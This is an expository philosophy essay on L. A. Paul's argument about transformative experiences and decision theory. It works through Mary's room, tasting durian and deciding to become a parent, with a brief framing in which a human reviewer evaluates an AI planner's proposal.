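# Transformative experience and choosing futures whose value cannot be known in advance

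## Why some choices resist evaluation in advance

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her core preferences. In the encyclopedia article *Transformative Experience*, Crockett (2026) lists examples including becoming a parent, moving to a new country, going to war and facing a serious illness. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in a 2014 book, also titled *Transformative Experience*. She argued that people cannot rationally choose such experiences by asking themselves what they would be like, which is how people usually think they make these choices.

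The same difficulty faces anyone who must judge an unfamiliar way of life for other people. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way of life for a large population. The people living under the plan would feel things nobody has felt before and come to want things few people want today. A human reviewer must approve or reject the plan before anyone carries it out, which is roughly how the AI safety proposals known as open agency divide the work. The AI can supply as much description as the reviewer asks for, but she still has to evaluate lives unlike any she knows, using preferences that the people living those lives may not share.

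### The standard method

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers a method for ordinary cases. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, and Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, describe it in nearly the same terms:

1. Take one option and assign a value, or utility, to each outcome it might lead to.
2. Assign a probability to each of those outcomes.
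3. Multiply each value by its probability and add up the products. The total is the option's expected utility.
4. Do the same for every other option, and choose one with the highest total.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, writes the third step as a formula. For an act A,

EU(A) = Σ p(A > S) × u(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, S. The term p(A > S) is the probability that S would hold if the person did A, and u(A & S) is the utility she would get from doing A in that state.

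Suppose a commuter can cycle to work or catch the bus, and the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of rain. She values a dry ride at 10, a wet ride at −4, and the bus at 5 in any weather. Cycling has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8, which beats the bus. At a 40 percent chance of rain, it would fall to 4.4, and the bus would be the better choice. She gets the probabilities from the forecast and the values from her memory of getting soaked on a bicycle and riding that bus.

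Few people do this arithmetic in daily life, and Paul does not require it. She asks only for rough values and rough probabilities, and she allows for some ignorance and error, but the estimates must be based on evidence. She borrows an example from the decision theorist Paul Weirich, in which someone takes the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. The choice is irrational even though it may follow perfectly from what that person believes and wants.

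### Two kinds of transformation, and subjective value

A choice is hard to evaluate in advance when the chooser has no memory of the kind of experience it would bring. *Epistemic transformation* is learning what an experience is like when the only way to learn it is to have the experience, as when someone sees colour for the first time. *Personal transformation* is a change in a person's core preferences, or in what it is like to be that person. An experience can transform someone epistemically without transforming them personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says that new tastes and colours probably involve only epistemic transformation, and Paul allows that some people have a child without any personal transformation.

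Personal transformation can also give people preferences they could not have had before. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had. A person may therefore rank the same options differently before and after the decision, and at each time she may have higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer) that support her current ranking.

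*Subjective value* is Paul's term for the value an outcome has because of what it is like to live it. This includes more than pleasure and pain, because holding a belief, loving someone and pursuing an ambition also feel like something. It excludes moral value and effects on other people, and Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, stresses how much that is. Paul agrees that someone can rationally refuse to join a war because she thinks it is unjust, whatever soldiering is like. Paul's argument is about people who want to choose by what their lives will be like, which she takes to be the usual approach to big personal decisions in affluent Western societies.

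### Mary and the limits of description

Paul doubts that any description, however good, could take the place of experience, and the reason is a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) imagines that Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television, she has learned everything that a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology contain, including what goes on in people's brains when they look at ripe tomatoes. Jackson thinks it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees something red.

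Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical, by arguing that Mary knew all the physical facts but still missed some fact. The philosopher David Lewis (1988) rejected that conclusion, arguing in *What Experience Teaches* that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognise it, and involves no extra fact. Philosophers have published more than a thousand papers on what Mary did or did not know (*Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, The Philosophers' Magazine). Paul takes no side. She needs only the point on which Jackson and Lewis agree, that before her release Mary lacks something her lessons did not give her.

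Paul then has Mary decide whether to leave the room. Seeing red might delight or terrify her. Even if she knew that she would feel joy, she would not know how intense it would be, or what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know the value of seeing red until she has seen it.

Paul's argument goes beyond Jackson's in two places. First, Jackson's claim is about what Mary knows, and he says outright that "powers of imagination are not to the point", so Paul needs separate support for any link between imagining an outcome and valuing it. Second, Jackson's Mary has a completed science of the brain, and Paul concedes in a footnote that such a Mary might be able to work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets this possibility aside because ordinary people have no such science. That is reasonable for ordinary people, but less clearly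 so for a reviewer whose planner can predict human reactions very well. The planner might forecast how people would respond to a new experience without being able to convey the experience to anyone.

### Paul's argument

The argument in its general form has three assumptions, a description of the case, and a conclusion:

1. Subjective value matters to the choice, and matters too much for the chooser to leave it out.
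2. A person assesses the subjective value of an outcome by imagining what it would be like for her to live it.
3. She can imagine this only if she has already had an experience of that kind.
4. At least one of her options leads to an experience of a kind she has never had.
5. So she cannot assess that option's subjective value, and she cannot rationally choose for or against it on that basis.

In defence of premise 1, Paul argues that an outcome's subjective value might be so high or so low that it swamps everything else about the outcome. She grants that other considerations can swamp subjective value when the stakes are small. If Australia paid foreign tourists a large sum to try Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, a tourist could sensibly take the money without considering the taste. Several philosophers reply that moral and other non-subjective values often settle much bigger decisions too,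 while Villiger sides with Paul. The swamping argument seems weaker than it first looks, though, because it claims only that swamping is possible. A chooser with any evidence about how often it happens could treat it as one more probability.

Bykvist objects most strongly to premise 2. He finds two ideas of subjective value in the book. On the first, an experience has subjective value for a person if she cares about it for the way it feels. She can then know that it will have value for her just by knowing that she will like it, which she can know without knowing what it is like. On the second, the feel of an experience contributes value whether or not she cares about it. This saves the premise, but it implies that an extremely bitter fruit could be subjectively good for someone who finds it disgusting. The first idea is more natural. If it is right, the chooser's real problem is to find evidence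 about her own future reactions.

Paul also insists on imagination because she wants people to make such choices authentically, from their own point of view and as an expression of who they are. Villiger points out that even someone who miraculously knew the subjective value of an outcome would not choose authentically, in Paul's sense, unless she had imagined that outcome.

Premise 3 rests on cases like Mary's, where it looks strongest, but most new experiences have some familiar parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amy Kind holds that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary new one. Paul partly concedes this in the afterword to her book where, according to Bykvist, she suggests that only some features of an experience may affect its subjective value, and that a person may have experienced those features before.

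Paul's argument allows that a guess about the value could be right. Mary might correctly guess that colour will frighten her, but only by luck, since she would have no evidence for the guess. A decision rule that works without probabilities does not help, because it still requires values for the outcomes. Under the maximin rule, for example, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The commuter could apply it without a forecast. Her worst outcome is −4 on the bicycle and 5 on the bus, so she catches the bus. Mary cannot apply the rule because she has no such number for seeing red.

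### Which step fails

Epistemic transformation blocks step one of the method, which is to assign a value to each outcome. Mary may be certain that she will see red if she leaves the room, so she can assign a probability in step two. But she cannot assign a value to seeing red, so she has nothing to multiply in step three or compare in step four. Staying in the room is no more rational, because she would have to compare it with leaving to judge it better. For the same reason, Paul concludes that a person who imagines parenthood and decides against it has chosen no more rationally than one who imagines it and decides in favour.

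Personal transformation affects step one differently, by giving the chooser more than one set of values to enter. Suppose the commuter knows that a season of cycling would make her fond of rain. She would then value a wet ride at 8, and the bus, which would bore her, at 1. At a 40 percent chance of rain, the bus scores higher on her present values, by 5 to 4.4, while the bicycle scores higher on her later values, by 9.2 to 1. The method gives two verdicts even though she is uncertain only about the weather, because none of the four steps specifies whether to use her present or later values. A taste for rain is a minor preference, but the same problem arises when core preferences change. Pettigrew describes decision theory as ambiguous in such cases.

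An experience that transforms a person in both ways combines the two failures. In a passage that Bykvist quotes, Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because a chooser who does not know what the experience is like also does not know how it will change her preferences. She could not work out the second set of values even if she had decided to use it. Villiger adds that the problem can extend beyond subjective value, since the chooser may also come to weigh her other values differently. Paul proposes that people choose for the sake of revelation, which means discovering what the experience is like, whether it turns out good or bad.

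Parts of this argument were published before 2014. Lewis had argued that lessons cannot replace having an experience, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote in 2006 about "big decisions", which change the person who makes them. Villiger credits Paul with connecting the two kinds of change and proposing that together they create a distinct puzzle about choice.

### Deliberation or consistency

All of this treats decision theory as something a person can use to make up her mind. Many decision theorists instead hold what Pettigrew calls the preference-first conception, on which preferences are the only psychologically real attitudes and rationality puts conditions on them. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If her preferences meet all the conditions, a theorem guarantees that they can be represented by probabilities and utilities, so that she ranks her options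 exactly by expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. These numbers summarise her ranking and are derived from her preferences, so she cannot cite them as reasons for those preferences.

On the deliberative conception, by contrast, probabilities and utilities are real states of mind that a person can consult to reach a decision or defend one. Pettigrew holds that Paul's challenge applies only to this conception. On the preference-first conception, if Mary prefers leaving to staying and this fits with her other preferences, she has violated no rule. Villiger distinguishes a further, purely evaluative reading, on which only the choice itself counts. Suppose someone resolves to try for a child if it rains on her next birthday. On this reading, her choice is rational as long as it maximises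 expected utility, even if her way of reaching it was arbitrary. Paul assumes that utilities correspond to something psychologically real, and she acknowledges that sophisticated decision theorists often use the theory to evaluate choices rather than to prescribe how people should deliberate.

Yoaav Isaacs based an objection on this in 2020. As Villiger reports it, Isaacs argues that in standard decision theory people choose by their current preferences, and that they can have those preferences without access to their utilities. On this view, neither kind of transformation poses a special problem, and transformative decisions are decisions under uncertainty, perhaps a great deal of it.

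This seems right as a point about the standard theory, but it offers less to a person who has not yet formed a preference or who owes somebody an explanation. A reviewer who approves the planner's proposal and a reviewer who rejects it could both have perfectly consistent preferences, and neither could defend the decision by pointing to that consistency. The deliberative conception is the relevant one for this task, but Isaacs's remark about uncertainty still applies there. A reviewer who cannot imagine an outcome may still be able to assign probabilities to how good it will be, if she has evidence for them. Bykvist makes much the same reply to Paul. The cases that follow start with a fruit whose taste is the only unknown, then turn to parenthood and new senses. The chooser's values are also at stake in the next cases, which involve wine, lost ideals, vampires and an AI assistant. The last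 cases consider future selves as judges and an AI plan for a world nobody has lived in.

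## Tasting a fruit nobody can describe to you

Durian is a large, strong-smelling fruit from Southeast Asia, and Paul uses it as an example of a taste that nobody can learn from a description. A person who eats it for the first time has an epistemic transformation, but her ambitions, attachments and other tastes stay the same. Before she tries it, the only obstacle to using the standard method is that she has no value to enter for the taste of durian. The case is useful for asking whether she has to know what the fruit tastes like to assign that value.

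### Treating the value as an uncertain fact

Pettigrew thinks she does not. He first called his reply the redescription strategy and later the fine-graining response. He divides each state of the world into finer states, which specify the chooser's utilities as well as the facts outside her. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the utility functions she might turn out to have, a fine-grained state has the form "S, and my utility function is uᵢ", and he sets

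u(A & S & my utility function is uᵢ) = uᵢ(A & S)

Eating durian in a state where she values it at 10 is worth 10. She can fill in every such value because the description of each state contains it. She still does not know which state she is in, but she can assign probabilities to the states, as the commuter did with the rain.

Suppose a familiar fruit is worth 5 to her. Of the people who have tried the new one, 60 percent value it at 10 and 40 percent at −2. If she has no other evidence, and no reason to think herself unlike them, she can adopt those percentages as her own probabilities:

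EU(new fruit) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2

This beats 5, so it is rational for her to taste the new fruit, even though there is a 40 percent chance that she will wish she hadn't. She does not need a list of the possible tastes to work this out. She needs a list of possible values, which are only numbers, and evidence about which of them is likely to be hers. (For a fruit it seems fair to assume that the list leaves nothing important out.)

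The margin is small, though. Tasting is the better choice only if more than 7 in 12 tasters, about 58.3 percent, are pleased, and a survey of a hundred people could easily be off by more than the margin.

*A rational route to transformative decisions* (Villiger, 2021) raises a harder problem, taken from Isaacs. Utility scales have no fixed zero point or unit, so one person's 10 need not equal another's. If the tasters' numbers were all slightly too high and had to be multiplied by 0.9 to match the chooser's standards, the new fruit would score 4.68 and she should stick with the familiar one. Isaacs argues that comparing two people's utilities requires two anchors (outcomes whose utilities can be matched across both scales), which ordinary survey data do not include.

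For a fruit, a rough fix seems possible. The tasters and the chooser could take two foods they all know, say ripe mango and raw onion, and assume that everyone feels much the same about them. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) describes a standard technique that could then place durian on the same scale. Mango, as the best outcome, gets a utility of 10, and onion, as the worst, gets 0. If a taster is indifferent between durian for certain and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of mango and a 25 percent chance of onion, durian gets 7.5. Randell objects that the technique goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable, as she thinks it is in mountaineering. That objection hardly applies to fruit, unless the taster enjoys the risk of trying it.

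### The mystery box

Fine-graining assumes that a person can have evidence about an experience's value without knowing what the experience is like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) defends this assumption with a story about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. She reads that a funfair outside has a "Mystery Closet", where visitors undergo an extremely rare experience. Thousands have gone in, all of them reported valuing the experience greatly, and entry is free. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the closet becomes a mystery box, and nobody who looks inside can describe what it is like. Mary has excellent evidence that she would value the experience too, so it is rational for her to look.

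Two people can also value the same taste differently. Mary may prefer the taste of sugar to the taste of salt while her guard prefers salt, even if sugar tastes exactly the same to both of them. Because the value of a taste depends partly on the taster's attitude, Dougherty and colleagues treat knowing what something tastes like as separate from knowing the value of that taste.

The box is an easy case because the reports are unanimous. In a second example, half the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, so Mary should give each reaction a probability of 0.5. Dougherty and colleagues think it plausible that she should refuse the fruit if she dislikes risk and may eat it if she enjoys risk. They report in a footnote that Paul, in correspondence with them, agreed that Mary can rationally rely on what people say in both examples. Paul thought the difficulty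 arises in cases where people's valuations vary widely.

That concession is a large one, because familiar experiences can vary widely too. Dougherty and colleagues distinguish not knowing which experience one will have from not knowing what a given experience is like. Someone walking home under a grey sky does not know whether she will get wet, but she knows what both walks are like. If a bat's echolocation feels only one way, a person could know which experience she would have as a bat and still have no idea what it is like. Decision theory exists to deal with the first kind of uncertainty, about which outcome will occur.

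Sometimes the evidence is too messy to give a clear probability. In a more realistic version of the durian example, a guidebook tells Mary that many people consider it a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting, a pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards shrug. She cannot tell how large the minority is, or how much pleasure a "delicacy" brings. Some philosophers would let her use a range of probabilities. In the earlier numerical example, if between 50 and 70 percent of tasters are pleased, the new fruit's expected utility lies between 4 and 6.4, which doesn't settle whether she should choose it over a familiar fruit worth 5. But she would have the same problem with a mango that had an unclear chance of being rotten, even though she knows what both good and rotten mangoes taste like.

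### Learning from fruit already eaten

A taster can also use foods she has already tried to predict whether she will like a new one. Someone who has always found soy sauce, Parmesan and anchovies revolting has good reason to expect that she will dislike Vegemite. In 2020 Zimmerman and Ullman built a computer model of this kind of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites their model in support of the view that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things.

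The model represents each food by its shape, its colour and five basic tastes, each of which is either present or absent. It sorts foods into a tree, from food in general down to fruit, grapes and particular kinds of grape, and it can add a new branch when a food fits none of the existing ones. Within a kind of food, colour varies more than shape or taste. Zimmerman and Ullman gave the model a history of eating green grapes and green broccoli, which taste different, and then presented it with something yellow and grape-shaped. The model predicted that the new food would probably taste like a green grape and bring about as much pleasure. They also allow the utility function to include a separate term for novelty, positive or negative, so a person could value durian partly because it opens a new branch of the tree.

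This shows that a fairly simple calculation can produce a sensible estimate from past meals. It is weaker evidence about people, since the researchers set the model's parameters by hand and did not compare its predictions with anyone's choices about food. The yellow grape is also an easy case. Paul could reply, as she does to similar arguments about parenthood, that someone who already knows roughly how it will taste faces little or no epistemic transformation. Zimmerman and Ullman acknowledge that the model would not easily handle a choice to trade one sense for another.

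They also ran four experiments with people recruited online, none of which involved an unfamiliar food. In the first two, participants imagined choosing between five minutes of petting a puppy and five minutes of a mildly painful electric shock. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65. In the first experiment, 71 percent of the 79 participants said they would press a button that made the puppy 20 points more pleasant for five minutes. In the second, the button made the shock more pleasant than the puppy, and only 31 of 64 said they would press it. Zimmerman and Ullman can explain that split by assuming that people judge the result mostly by their new preferences but give their present ones a weight of about 0.1.

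In the third experiment, 24 of 64 participants would press a button that made them certain the puppy was behind the left-hand door, without revealing whether it was. In the fourth, participants could trade intelligence for happiness or the reverse. Of 107 people, 54 chose to change nothing, 30 to become less intelligent and happier, and 23 to become more intelligent and less happy.

These answers all concern imaginary devices, and nearly three in ten people refused even the button that only made a puppy nicer, so a general dislike of tampering probably explains some of the reluctance. But the second experiment does suggest that people hesitate to have their preferences changed even when they know what both experiences are like. Tasting a fruit doesn't raise this worry about changed preferences, so if choosing to taste it is irrational, the reason must be that the person doesn't know how it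 tastes.

### Choosing for the taste without imagining it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul's answer to cases like the mystery box is that people who choose based purely on values are not choosing based on what the experience will be like. Someone who looks in the box because everyone else came away pleased would have looked just as readily if it had contained a quite different pleasure. Paul also wants the chooser to assign the value herself, since otherwise the choice is not authentic.

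"On the basis of what it is like" could refer to the chooser's aim or to her evidence. A person who buys durian because most people love it is still aiming at a taste she will enjoy, but she has learned about it from other people instead of from her imagination. Dougherty and colleagues draw this distinction. They argue that authenticity, if it requires anything here, requires people to aim at satisfying their own preferences and doesn't limit how they find out what will satisfy them. Pettigrew makes the related point that the chooser would throw out the survey figures if she learned that the tasters disagreed with her about everything else, whereas someone merely deferring to the majority would not.

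Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, asks why the missing information should matter so much. People usually know a fair amount about how a new experience will feel. They lack only what she calls exact phenomenal information, which nobody can get without having the experience. Paul accepts that a person can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, though hardly anyone has this information about shark attacks. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that a particular swimmer would find the attack ecstatic, and Friedman sees no reason to take similar doubts more seriously elsewhere. She also points out that the requirement to form preferences by imagining outcomes comes from Paul, not from decision theory.

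According to Villiger's *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023), Paul agrees that information from other people can make the standard method usable again and a choice technically rational, but she objects that the chooser loses her authenticity. For a piece of fruit, that loss seems negligible. People often order unfamiliar dishes on a friend's recommendation, and few feel alienated from their choice.

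### Leaving the taste out of the calculation

Another reply to Paul is that the chooser may not need to know the unknown value. A guest whose host has grown a durian and is waiting for her to try it might eat it out of politeness, whatever it tastes like. Bykvist and Stefánsson argued in 2017 that epistemically transformative experiences pose no general problem for rational choice. As Villiger summarises their position, the values a person can assess in advance are often enough, at least if she is not a "texture fetishist", someone to whom the precise feel of an experience matters in its own right. Bykvist and Stefánsson accept that Paul's problem arises for one particular type of agent, but they conclude that her own solution, choosing for the sake of revelation, does not help that agent. One reason to agree is that if an unknown feel can outweigh every other consideration, it can presumably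 outweigh the value of discovering it.

*Breaking Up Rationally* (2025) turns a similar idea into a procedure with five levels. A person starts with moral values and goes on to the next level only if those values don't settle the choice. If they do, her ignorance of the subjective value no longer matters.

Villiger disagrees, and defends Paul's claim that an unknown subjective value can always outweigh the known ones. His main target is an example by Reuter and Messerli about whether Mary should have a child. Her partner's wishes count for 40 percent of the decision, money for 35 percent, and what parenthood would be like for 25 percent. Each option gets a score from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Her partner wants a child, so having one scores 1 and remaining childless scores 0. Neither option is better financially, so both score 0.5 on money. Without the third criterion, which is unknown, the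 weighted total is 0.575 for having a child and 0.175 for remaining childless. Even if having a child then scores 0 on that criterion and remaining childless scores 1, the totals are 0.575 and 0.425, so Mary can apparently decide without knowing what parenthood would be like.

Villiger replies that the example works only because scores are capped between 0 and 1, so what parenthood is like can shift the comparison by at most 0.25. Expected utility theory does not require such a cap, and without one a sufficiently miserable experience would cancel any advantage in the other two criteria. He also doubts that Mary could settle on a weight of 25 percent before she knows what she is weighing. In Reuter and Messerli's survey, people gave subjective value an average weight of only 17 percent, but Chituc and colleagues repeated the study and found signs that people gave it little weight because they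 could not evaluate it.

I wouldn't expect any of this to trouble the guest with the durian, because the limit on how bad the fruit can taste comes from the fruit, not from her scoring system.

### When the range of values is known

Paul herself grants that the value of tasting a new fruit has such limits. In a passage that Villiger quotes, she asks, "How good (or bad) could the experience of tasting this new fruit be?" She thinks people can know the approximate range of values for some new experiences because they know enough about experiences of that type. Villiger adds that knowing only that something is a fruit is not enough, since an unknown fruit might be poisonous or hallucinogenic. The taster also needs to hear that durian is edible, that it smells foul, and that some people find it delicious and others disgusting. She can then use the best and worst things she has eaten to set the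 limits.

Suppose the guest concludes that the taste will be worth between −10 and 10, and that refusing the fruit is worth 0. If pleasing her host is worth 25, eating the fruit is worth at least 15, and she can decide without probabilities. If pleasing him is worth only 4, the total lies between −6 and 14, and she needs evidence about how likely she is to enjoy the taste. A known advantage settles the choice when it is larger than the greatest possible loss from the unknown experience. So the outweighing argument holds only where the chooser cannot set a close enough limit on the experience's value, and Villiger finds no comparable fact about parenthood that would set such a limit.

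Whether to try an unfamiliar fruit depends as much on the alternative as on the range of values the fruit might have. Villiger imagines Ann, who gets migraines lasting several days if she does not eat soon after her blood sugar drops. It drops while she is walking in the Indonesian backcountry, where the only food for sale is durian. If even the nastiest durian is better than a migraine, she should eat it. Suppose instead that durian might make her vomit and bring on a slightly worse migraine, so that its value could be anywhere from −55 to 10, while going without is worth −50. Villiger assumes that she treats every value in the range as equally likely, which gives durian an expected utility of −22.5, so she should still eat it. On another day, she passes a fruit stall in town when she is neither hungry nor curious. Going without is now worth 0. If the value of durian could be anywhere from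 −15 to 8, its expected utility is −3.5, so she should not eat it.

This method's weak point is that it treats all the values as equally likely. If Ann knew that most people with tastes like hers loved durian, she would have no reason to use the midpoint of the range, and her best choice in town could easily change. But when the alternative is a migraine, even the worst-tasting durian would be better, so durian is the better choice whatever the probabilities are.

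Paul is still right that Ann cannot know what durian tastes like, or exactly how much she will enjoy it, until she has eaten some. Ann also cannot choose by imagining the taste, so her choice will not be authentic in the sense Paul cares about. But this does not show that she cannot rationally choose durian for its subjective value, because it wrongly assumes that she can assess that value only through imagination. If she knows the range of values the experience could have, she can sometimes choose by comparing the limits of that range with the value of the alternative. In other cases she needs only reasonable probabilities for the values in between.

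## Becoming a parent on other people's testimony

Someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot try a little and stop, as a person tasting durian can. Having a child may also change what she cares about. But she has plenty of testimony, because parents are easy to find and most will talk about the experience. Much of the dispute over Paul's main example is about how far a childless person can rely on that testimony.

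### Why Paul thinks neither answer is rational

Paul describes a couple who could have a child and are deciding whether they want one. They ask the questions that guides for prospective parents recommend, such as whether a baby would make their lives more meaningful and how they see themselves in five or ten years. They imagine both futures and pick the better one. Paul argues that this method cannot make either choice rational.

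Her reason is that a childless person is in Mary's position, never having seen and touched their own newborn. Paul suspects that that experience alone can produce much of the change that parents describe. Pregnancy, birth and exhaustion add to the change, and fathers as well as mothers go through hormonal changes. A woman who does not know what all this is like also cannot know what it will do to her. She may come to care less about her career, love her cat less, or love her partner either more or less. Some parents go through no deep personal change, but she cannot tell in advance whether she will be one of them.

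Suppose someone who cannot have children is heartbroken because she believes parenthood would have suited her better than the life she has. Paul concludes that this grief is not rational. She calls this implication of her argument disturbing, and adds that the grief is neither wrong nor blameworthy.

Paul thinks that looking after other people's children does not teach someone enough about what having their own would be like. It teaches them how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but it does not set off the bodily changes that come with pregnancy and birth. She also compares having one's own child to owning an original artwork, whose value depends partly on its origin.

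Paul rejects parents' reports partly because they cannot convey the experience. Lewis pointed out that being told Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite doesn't help someone who has never tasted Marmite, and Paul thinks descriptions of parenthood fail in the same way. Someone considering parenthood also cannot tell whose reports apply to her. In a 2013 blog post, Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy wrote that before having a child, a person can't know whether she is more like the parents she consults or more like the people without children.

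An example that Paul mentions only in passing separates these two complaints. Imagine that a perfect physical duplicate of you has a child and reports back. Paul thinks the duplicate probably could not tell you what it was like, but she accepts that if the duplicate told you what values to assign to the outcomes, you could use decision theory after all. She dismisses the case as science fiction, which it is, but her concession implies that a person can act rationally on testimony about how good parenthood is, without learning what it is like, if the witness resembles her closely enough. Paul (2019) still insists, correctly, that a woman who hears that she will be happier as a mother does not thereby know what being a mother will be like. But on Paul's own account of the duplicate, the woman may not need to know this to choose rationally.

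### Having known something similar

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that she knew what parenthood would be like before she had a child. Her feelings towards her sister, who is seven years younger, are partly parental. She had also watched a close friend with a new baby, and had loved that baby in a way that was new to her. When her own child arrived, she felt a kind of joy she had never felt before, but she had expected to, and she writes, "Loving my child feels much as I imagined it would."

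Harman grants that a prospective parent does not know whether she will have an easy baby or a sleepless one, or whether she will get postnatal depression. But these are ordinary uncertainties to which the parent can assign probabilities. Paul needs the stronger claim that the parent cannot know what any of these possibilities would be like. Harman thinks this is false, since someone who has been depressed before knows a good deal about what postnatal depression would be like.

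According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answered that Harman may have known what parenthood would be like, but that if so, becoming a parent was not transformative for her, because she had already been through the relevant transformation. This answer is consistent, but it makes the argument much narrower. The argument now applies only to people who have had no similar experience, and there may be few of them in a society where older children help to bring up younger ones. Harman's evidence also has a weakness, because she compared her expectations with the reality after she had a child, when her memory of them could easily have shifted to fit.

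In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy argues that most childless people are like a Mary who grew up in a pink room rather than a black-and-white one. If this Mary enjoys pink, she has some idea of how she will react to red, even though the colours differ. Similarly, parenthood consists of many experiences, such as caring for someone, playing with them and getting angry with them, and nearly everybody has had experiences of these types with other people.

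One could reply, drawing on Paul's remarks about babysitting, that all of these experiences feel different with one's own child. Krishnamurthy objects that every experience is unique in some respect. Nobody has eaten chocolate ice cream on this day, in this weather and this mood, before, yet people predict quite well whether they will enjoy it. If small differences ruled out prediction, hardly any everyday choice would be rational.

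Paul can avoid that result by saying that only large differences matter. She seems to rely on this, since her argument is about a first child, and she allows that descriptions might help someone who already has one. Krishnamurthy thinks the argument should apply equally to a second child, since a parent has no experience of that child before it exists. If someone can learn enough about having a second child from having a first, Paul has to explain why someone learns so little about having a child from years of caring for a small sister. Her explanation is largely biological. But she also believes a version of the argument covers adoption, where neither parent goes through pregnancy, so biology can't be the whole explanation.

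Krishnamurthy's simplest point is that expected utility requires an estimate of an outcome's value, and people can estimate what they do not know. Paul claims that a prospective parent cannot determine the value "with any degree of accuracy at all", which is a strong claim to make about a woman who has spent years around babies and knows whether she liked it.

### Imagination as a skill

The philosopher Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood is hard but possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people vary in this ability, and that someone with enough of it can start from a familiar experience and scale it up. Someone who can imagine an evening of babysitting might then imagine a weekend alone with the baby, then a month, then a month with no one to take the baby back. Novels and films may help her imagine parts she would not have thought of.

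Nomy Arpaly thinks that much of what surprises people about transformative experiences is detail they could have worked out but never thought of. She blames our "crappy" imaginations. Most people, for example, have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. People also overrate their imaginations, so they dismiss testimony that would have corrected them. Her example is a family who don't believe a depressed relative's account of what depression is like.

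Paul could accept a good deal of this. She says that her argument depends on practical limits, and that finding out the values in advance is not metaphysically impossible. A person with a poor imagination still has no good estimate of them, even if she might have made one with a better imagination. But Kind suggests that she can practise imagining, and Arpaly that she should trust parents' reports more than her own picture of parenthood, especially where the two conflict.

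According to Villiger, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This weakens the case for being especially distrustful of forecasts about parenthood, though it does not show that those forecasts are good.

### Money, sleep and duty

A childless person can know many facts about parenthood without knowing what it is like. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, notes that children cost money and ruin their parents' sleep. A childless person could even sample the lost sleep by setting alarms to go off at random through the night. Sharadin nonetheless accepts Paul's claim that the unknown part of the experience can outweigh facts like these, so someone could know exactly how much money and sleep she would lose and still wonder whether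 to have a child.

Krishnamurthy disagrees. Suppose a woman is one of the last two members of a dying culture and believes she has a duty to keep it alive. She might not care at all what motherhood would be like for her, and she can find out that she doesn't care by asking herself. Paul replied online that a person who really ignores what parenthood will be like can choose rationally, but that people don't usually decide this way.

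So the disagreement is partly about how people actually decide. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), Bykvist and Stefánsson present Paul's conclusion as conditional on what she sees as her culture's model of rational decision-making. People in Reuter and Messerli's survey gave little weight to subjective value, which suggests that the model may not describe many of them.

That weight was an average, though, so it could mean that everyone cares a little about the experience, or that most people ignore it and a few care about little else. Paul's argument would still apply to those few. And if Chituc and colleagues are right that people found subjective value hard to evaluate, participants may have cared about the experience but left it out because they didn't know what to say.

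Another way to find out is to let people describe such decisions in their own words. Crockett recommends a 2024 study by Hechtlinger and colleagues, *The psychology of life's most important decisions*, as a promising example of this approach, and also cites it in support of the claim that many of life's most important decisions are transformative. If so, parenthood is one instance of a common problem. But people can make a life-changing decision without basing it on how they imagine the result, so the claim doesn't establish how much weight they give to what an experience will be like.

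### Predicting one's reaction

Sharadin sets aside money and sleep, but he thinks a prospective parent can predict whether the unknown part of the experience will be good or bad for her. What an experience is like for someone depends on both the experience and the person. For example, a supertaster, who has more taste buds than most people and more sensitive ones, can expect before she tries Vegemite that she will dislike it. She can rely on the generalisation that supertasters tend to dislike Vegemite, which Sharadin calls a "linking principle".

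His example for parenthood is depression. Research has linked depression in parents, especially mothers, to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and the parents of children with these disorders report more stress and lower well-being. So a woman who is currently depressed has some reason to expect parenthood to go badly for her, and perhaps to wait. The reason is modest because it combines two statistical tendencies, neither of which holds for everyone.

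Paul could object that parenthood changes people, so facts about a woman as she is now are a poor guide to how she will react to it. Sharadin replies that the changes are predictable too. A selfish man who adopts a puppy may become less selfish, but nobody expects him to become completely selfless. A woman can ask how parenthood changed people who were once like her, and then how people who changed in that way feel about being parents.

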